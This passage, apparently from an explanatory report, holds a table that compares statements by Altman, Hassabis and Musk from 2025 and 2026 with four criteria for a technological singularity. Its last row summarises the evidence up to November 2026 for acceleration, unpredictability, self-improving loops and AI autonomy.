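The table compares the leaders' statements with four possible criteria for a singularity, and the last row gives the evidence up to November 2026.

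| Statement | Acceleration | Unpredictability | Self-improving loop | Autonomy with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Claimed, as a smooth curve | Claimed for discoveries, not for daily life | "Larval", with people doing the research | Not claimed; self-building robots are still to come |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | Claimed for coding and parts of science | Not claimed | Not claimed | Agents "starting to work"; independence not claimed |
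| Musk, July and November 2026 | Implied by recent advances | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Altman, July 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Evidence | Strong on several measures of AI, weaker for technology in general | Partial: experts struggle to keep up, but some forecasts succeed | Partial: machines do more of the work, while people set goals and check results | Operational autonomy only; no clear case of goal autonomy, and no independence |
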